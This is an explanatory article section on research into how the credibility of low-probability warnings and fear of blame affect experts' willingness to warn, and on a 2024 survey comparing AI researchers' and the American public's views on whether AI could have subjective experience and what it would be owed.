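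A low number may, however, make a warning harder to believe. In the conference presentation *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, Neto, Lewis and Caviola (2023) reported that people find low-probability estimates less credible than high-probability ones. This is hard to justify, because every low probability that something will happen implies a high probability that it won't. A 9% chance of dying within five years is the same as a 91% chance of surviving them, so a patient who believes one figure should believe the other.

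In the first of these experiments, 389 policymakers rated two statements from an imagined United Nations climate report. They considered a 5% chance of at least 6.3°F of warming less credible than a 95% chance of at least 3.8°F. In another version, the low-probability statement was about unusually little warming (a 5% chance of 3.8°F or less), so disbelief in extreme heat is unlikely to explain the result. The difference was small (0.28 standard deviations) and was nearly the same in a sample of 37 judges and 271 lawyers (0.26). It was larger (0.59) among 201 doctors who rated a consultant's claims about how much early exercise shortens hospital stays. The stated probability also affected how inclined the doctors were to recommend the exercises.

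Neto and colleagues suggest that people find credibility hard to judge, so they answer an easier question instead, such as how likely the event is. A low number may also draw attention to the possibility that the event won't happen. Words can do this too. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, a 2025 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, warns against calling low-probability outcomes "unlikely". A phrase such as "a small chance" keeps attention on the outcome.

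Adding a second, more extreme estimate may partly close the credibility gap between low and high probabilities. In their fourth experiment, with 799 online participants, Neto and colleagues gave some people such an estimate, so that a 5% chance of at least 6.3°F of warming came with a 1% chance of at least 10.26°F. The gap appears to have been smaller for these people, perhaps because 5% looks less negligible next to 1%.

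Stating a probability could therefore protect a warner's reputation afterwards and still weaken the warning when people first hear it. But the experiments on credibility compared low probabilities with high ones. An expert who thinks a risk is 5% cannot honestly state a high number and can only decide whether to state the 5%. The weather research is closer to that decision, and it supports giving the number. The presentation seems to be an early form of "Communicating Tail-Risk Credibly", a paper by the same three authors that Lewis listed in March 2025 as invited for revision at *Nature Climate Change*.

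Objective evidence also makes people more willing to warn. An expert who points out an asteroid visible through a telescope is unlikely to face much blame if it misses. Many warnings about new technologies depend instead on models and expert judgment, so people have to trust the person giving the warning.

People are also much more likely to warn about an unlikely, large-scale risk when others have already done so. In a group of ten experts, one might be willing to speak alone, another only after one person has spoken, a third only after two have, and so on. All ten would end up speaking, but none would if the first stayed silent. In a simulation by Caviola and colleagues, differences of opinion among experts set off this kind of cascade, because those who thought the risk very likely were more willing to speak first. Caviola believes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made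 it easier for others to warn about misaligned AI, and that letters with many signatures help for the same reason.

A cascade can also spread a mistake. The first expert to speak may be the most pessimistic, much as the most optimistic person decides in the unilateralist's curse. The other nine signatures add real evidence if those experts already shared the concern and were waiting for someone else to speak first, but they add little if the first expert persuaded them. The public usually cannot tell which has happened.

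### Worry and silence

Most of this evidence is about what people say they would feel or prefer. Participants in the storm, newspaper and AI studies imagined that they were going to warn, and rated their wish for anonymity or their worry about criticism. The virus study asked how willing people were to warn, but a gap of 0.69 on a seven-point scale cannot be used to estimate how many experts would keep a real danger to themselves. That number could be higher than the ratings suggest, since experts can lose jobs and funding, or lower, since many of them regard warning as part of their work.

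Outside the laboratory, fear of blame seems to suppress some reports. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a 2026 study of field epidemiologists, 24 survey respondents (42.9%) agreed that fear of punishment or blame for reporting had a high impact on outbreak notifications, and 39.3% said the same of pressure not to report. The sample is small, and respondents were describing a problem in their field, not necessarily their own behaviour. Some of the fear they described also concerned real outbreaks rather than false alarms. Local officials may worry that their superiors will blame them for failing to prevent an outbreak, which gives them a reason to hide it.

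Scientists who go silent often do so only partly or temporarily. *Public backlash against science communicators*, a 2026 interview study, found that every interviewee knew of or suspected cases of scientists censoring themselves. Some scientists had left contested subjects altogether, while others had only turned down certain media requests or left certain platforms. Several interviewees said that scientists who withdrew had later come back. Others thought the most visible scientists were those willing to put up with hostility. If so, the public hears mainly from people who tolerate it unusually well.

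The data on AI researchers are from mid-2024 at the latest. In 2026, staff at AI companies warned about the technology in public, and in July more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter urging the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Researchers may fear criticism less now that so many others have spoken. But the signatories could have feared it before and still signed, since signing with a thousand colleagues is much safer than speaking alone. Many of them may also think the danger is likely, which would give them less reason to expect the embarrassment of being proved wrong.

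## What AI researchers and the public believe about AI experience

The AI researchers in the *Crying wolf* studies answered the questions about criticism near the end of a longer survey, which was mostly about whether AI systems could ever have experiences of their own. Noemi Dreksler of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, managed the project. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) compares the researchers' answers with those of the American public.

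The idea came from Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University. David Chalmers, another NYU philosopher, helped design the survey. He is known for naming the "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why physical processes in a brain come with inner experience. Lewis designed the survey with several of the others and helped recruit participants and collect their answers. Other co-authors analysed the data and wrote the paper, which they released as a preprint.

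The survey defined subjective experience as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view". This included perceiving, such as seeing or hearing, and feeling, such as pleasure or pain. An AI system would have subjective experience if there were something it is like to be that system. This is separate from intelligence. In *A Future with Digital Minds?*, an interview for PRISM, an organisation concerned with machine sentience, Caviola says that a system could have a strong capacity for experience without being especially sophisticated. A system that writes good novels but feels nothing is also conceivable.

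### Who answered

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues emailed a random selection of people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The invitation reached 9,407 of them, and 582 (6.2%) answered at least the first question. The public sample came from the survey platform Prolific and matched the US population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The public sample size was 838 in the first version of the preprint and 825 in the revised version, which excludes 12 people who failed an attention check and one who left before reaching it.

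The survey's 6.2% response rate biases its results only if the people who answered think differently about AI experience from those who did not. The invitation mentioned AI but not experience, so it probably did not selectively draw people interested in that topic. People who disliked the topic could still quit once they saw it, but 502 of the 582 respondents finished. The respondents were mostly young academics. About two-thirds were 35 or younger, and fewer than one in five worked in industry, so their answers are a poor guide to what people at the leading AI companies believe. Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying those people separately.

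The low response rate also affects two of Lewis's other papers. According to Dreksler and colleagues, *Crying wolf* and *It Only Takes One*, the paper on unilateral decisions, used some of the answers to the extra questions. If the people who replied were unusual, the findings about AI researchers in those papers could be skewed in the same way.

### When AI might have experiences

Half the participants estimated the chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by each of three dates. All participants also estimated the chance that no such system would ever exist.

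| Median chance that AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| exists by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| exists by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| will never exist | 10% | 25% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. The researchers disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. The middle half of their answers ranged from 5% to 60% for 2034 and from 30% to 95% for 2100.

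The median researcher gave a 25% chance of AI consciousness within ten years. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats this figure as a share of researchers, writing that 25% of them expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. If every researcher had answered 25%, the median would be the same, but none of them would have expected AI consciousness within ten years.

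The other half of the participants instead named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers were 2030 for 10% and 2050 for 50% among both researchers and the public. For 90%, the researchers' median was 2100 and the public's was 2075. Participants couldn't answer "never" to this version, so even those who thought AI experience impossible had to name a year, however remote. Dreksler and colleagues think this may have made the forecasts earlier.

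For the near future, however, the version with fixed dates produced earlier forecasts. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers so that they could compare the two versions. On these curves, the median researcher given fixed dates put the chance by 2034 at 30%, and the median researcher given fixed probabilities put it at 12%. (The 30% differs slightly from the 25% in the table, probably because the analysis left out people whose answers no curve matched.) The version of the question thus made more difference than whether the respondent was an AI researcher.

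An earlier question in the same survey produced still higher expectations. It listed eight mental capacities, including subjective experience, and participants chose the earliest year in which an AI system would more likely than not have each one. Among the researchers, 59% chose 2024 or 2034 for subjective experience, which is hard to reconcile with the median estimate of a 25% chance by 2034. The answer options must explain part of the difference, because the only others were "2100 or later" and "never". Someone who expected it in 2050 had no accurate option and may have picked 2034. The question also came before the full definition, and its shorter description of subjective experience did not mention pain or pleasure.

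Asking about pain seems to make people more sceptical. Of the 254 researchers asked about AI systems able to experience pain and suffering, a third said such systems could never exist, and the median estimate for 2100 was a 40% chance. This is compatible with the 70% for subjective experience, since a system might see or hear without being able to suffer. But the definition of subjective experience had included pain as an example, and many participants probably gave it little thought until asked about it specifically. The public responded similarly in the question about eight capacities, where 24% said AI would never have subjective experience, 47% said it would never feel things like pleasure or pain, and 52% said it would never have emotions.

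Participants also guessed what other people would say. Among those asked to give probabilities for set dates, the median researcher expected fellow researchers to give a 50% chance by 2034, twice the real figure. The public also expected AI experts to say 50%. But researchers asked to give years for set probabilities guessed their colleagues' median year almost exactly, so it isn't clear that AI researchers are more sceptical than they realise.

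### Whether anyone could tell

None of these forecasts is evidence that an AI system has experiences or will have them. AI researchers know how the systems work, but that knowledge isn't enough to determine which physical systems have experiences, and the scientists and philosophers who study consciousness disagree about it. Many participants also used words like "consciousness" differently from philosophers. Only 53% of the researchers who answered a question about consciousness thought it required subjective experience, although many philosophers treat the two as the same thing.

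Other researchers study the systems directly. The overview *the state of ai consciousness research* describes work that applies methods from cognitive science to AI, on the premise that the results can rule out some answers about whether AI is conscious before anyone solves the hard problem. *AI and Consciousness* lists the neuroscientist Anil Seth, the philosopher Ned Block and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell among the sceptics, who think conscious AI is very distant if it is possible at all.

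In the survey, the median researcher and the median member of the public both gave a 60% chance that humans would be able to recognise experience in an AI system that really had it. Both groups mostly wanted to rely on technical AI researchers, neuroscientists and psychologists to judge this. The system's own statements about its experience were very or extremely important to 48% of the public and 34% of the researchers. Such statements are weak evidence from a system that has learned from human writing, because it can reproduce people's descriptions of their experiences whether or not it feels anything.

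The public was also more likely than the researchers to think that certain kinds of work require subjective experience. Among the public, 68% thought an AI system would need it to match a skilled human therapist and 61% thought so for a fair judge, compared with 43% and 33% of the researchers. People who hold this view and then encounter an AI system that is good at therapy have to either change their minds about what the work requires or conclude that the system feels something. Some will probably conclude that it does, even if only its skill has changed.

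### What people would owe such a system

Participants said how confident they would have to be that an AI system had subjective experience before it deserved at least some moral consideration, meaning that it would matter for its own sake. The median answer was 65% among researchers and 67% among the public. Sebo and the philosopher Robert Long have argued for a much lower threshold, because they think it would be irresponsible to ignore even a modest chance that a system has morally significant experiences.

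Expected value supports the lower threshold when precautions take little effort. If a company could prevent possible suffering in a system by changing a few lines of code, a 10% chance that the system suffers seems reason enough to do it. Precautions that take money or freedom away from people are harder to justify at 10%. Participants in the survey were not told what the consideration would require of people, so those who gave a high threshold may have been imagining something demanding, such as legal rights.

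Even when participants assumed that an AI system had experiences, they were more willing to give it duties than rights. Among researchers, 81% agreed that it should treat others well and 74% that it should be accountable for its actions, and slightly more of the public agreed with each. Only 29% of researchers and 36% of the public thought it should have some civil and political rights, such as voting or entering into contracts. Legal protection from harm had more support, from 57% of researchers and 48% of the public.

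More than 90% of both AI researchers and the public wanted society to protect the welfare of animals for their own sake. Surprisingly, 46% of researchers and 43% of the public wanted the same for AI systems with subjective experience, slightly fewer than for business corporations (47% and 49%), which are not generally thought to feel pain. So subjective experience alone does not seem to decide whose welfare people want to protect. It does matter, though, because only 12% of researchers and 22% of the public wanted to protect AI systems without it.

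### Whether to build it

Each participant also rated seven statements, chosen at random from 14, about risks and about what developers and governments should do. About 260 researchers and 380 members of the public rated each statement, so the margin of error is around five or six percentage points. The table shows the share of each group that agreed.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
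|---|---|---|
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 68% | 85% |
| Governments should pass regulation now | 41% | 66% |
| Developers should actively try to build it | 41% | 27% |
| Developers should never build it | 17% | 41% |
| Governments should ban it | 15% | 31% |

The two groups had made similar forecasts, but the public was more than twice as likely to say that developers should never build such systems. Part of the gap may be because more of the public thought that experience would make AI more dangerous to humanity (59%, compared with 46% of researchers). The researchers may also be reluctant to rule out a line of work in their own field.

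Members of the public were more likely to oppose building these systems than to support banning them. Asked whether developers should never build one, 41% agreed and 31% disagreed. Asked whether governments should ban them, 31% agreed and 41% disagreed. Some people may object to a technology without wanting the government to ban it, or may doubt that a ban would work.

Large majorities supported safeguards, but the statement referred only to avoiding "harms and risks". Participants who agreed could have wanted to protect people, the AI systems, or both, and Dreksler and colleagues say they can't separate these motives.

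A small experiment in the same survey comes closer to doing so. Participants imagined working at a technology company in 2034 and coming to believe that its largest AI model might have subjective experience. Some learned that the company had safeguards to reduce the chance that the model would have painful experiences, others that it had none, and the rest learned nothing about safeguards. They rated their support for the project from −2 to +2. Among researchers, average support was 0.54 with safeguards, 0.52 with no information and −0.60 without safeguards. The public's averages were 0.25, 0.04 and −0.70.

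These safeguards were for the model's benefit, so many participants apparently did care whether it suffered. Some may also have reasoned that a company careless about the model's suffering would be careless about other things. In both groups, hearing there were no safeguards reduced support far more than hearing about safeguards raised it, perhaps because people assume a company has some safeguards unless told otherwise.

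### Other surveys

Earlier surveys of the American public gave very different results. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues reported three nationally representative surveys from 2021 and 2023 with 3,500 participants in total. In 2023, 69% of respondents supported a ban on sentient AI, and the median forecast was that it would arrive in five years. A year later, Dreksler and colleagues found that 31% supported a ban, and the median forecast for when sentient AI would have an even chance of existing was 2050.

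Differences in wording and sampling probably explain much of the gap. Anthis and colleagues asked about "sentient" AI, which they define by the capacity for positive and negative experiences, and recruited from several commercial survey panels instead of Prolific. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a year. Neutral answers don't explain the gap either, since support for a ban in the 2024 survey would have been only 59% even if everyone without a view had favoured one. The results are too far apart for either survey to establish how many Americans would support a ban.

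Specialists' forecasts are closer to those of the AI researchers. In 2025, Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, forecasting or philosophy. Dreksler and colleagues report that the median specialist gave digital minds a 20% chance of existing by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The AI researchers who estimated probabilities put the chance at 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2050.

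The two groups were forecasting different things, however. Caviola told PRISM that the 2025 survey excluded very weak forms of consciousness, such as a brief flicker during training, which an AI researcher in 2024 could have counted. The specialists therefore gave similar or higher chances to something harder to achieve. This could reflect special knowledge, but it could equally be because people who choose to study digital minds probably find them plausible to begin with.

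The 2024 answers may also be out of date. At the time, 29% of the public sample had never used a generative AI system or had stopped after trying one once or twice. Members of the public who used AI more often were more favourable to developing systems with subjective experience and less favourable to banning them. If using AI causes this difference, opposition to such systems may have weakened as use has spread. But people who already liked AI may have used it more. Anthis and colleagues found that between 2021 and 2023 Americans became more concerned for the welfare of AI and also felt more threatened by it, so greater familiarity need not make people consistently more or less favourable to AI.

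### Predicting how personality traits go together

Lewis also co-wrote a paper on what AI systems can do, rather than what people believe about them. Lewis's March 2025 CV lists "AI Can Outperform Humans in Predicting Correlations Between Personality Items", by Philipp Schoenegger, Spencer Greenberg, Alexander Grishin, Lewis and Caviola, as forthcoming in *Communications Psychology*.

Personality items are questionnaire statements that people rate as true or false of themselves, such as "I enjoy large parties" or "I often worry". If people who say they enjoy large parties also tend to say they talk to strangers, the correlation between those items is positive. Predicting this correlation requires a sense of which traits usually occur together. People get that sense from knowing other people, and an AI system could get it from text or survey data.

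The finding in the title, that AI can do this better than humans, applies to systems that existed before March 2025. It concerns patterns across many people, so a system that correctly predicts that party-goers tend to talk to strangers could still be wrong about a particular one. Success at the task also doesn't suggest that the system has a personality or feelings of its own, since it can predict that worriers sleep badly without ever having worried.
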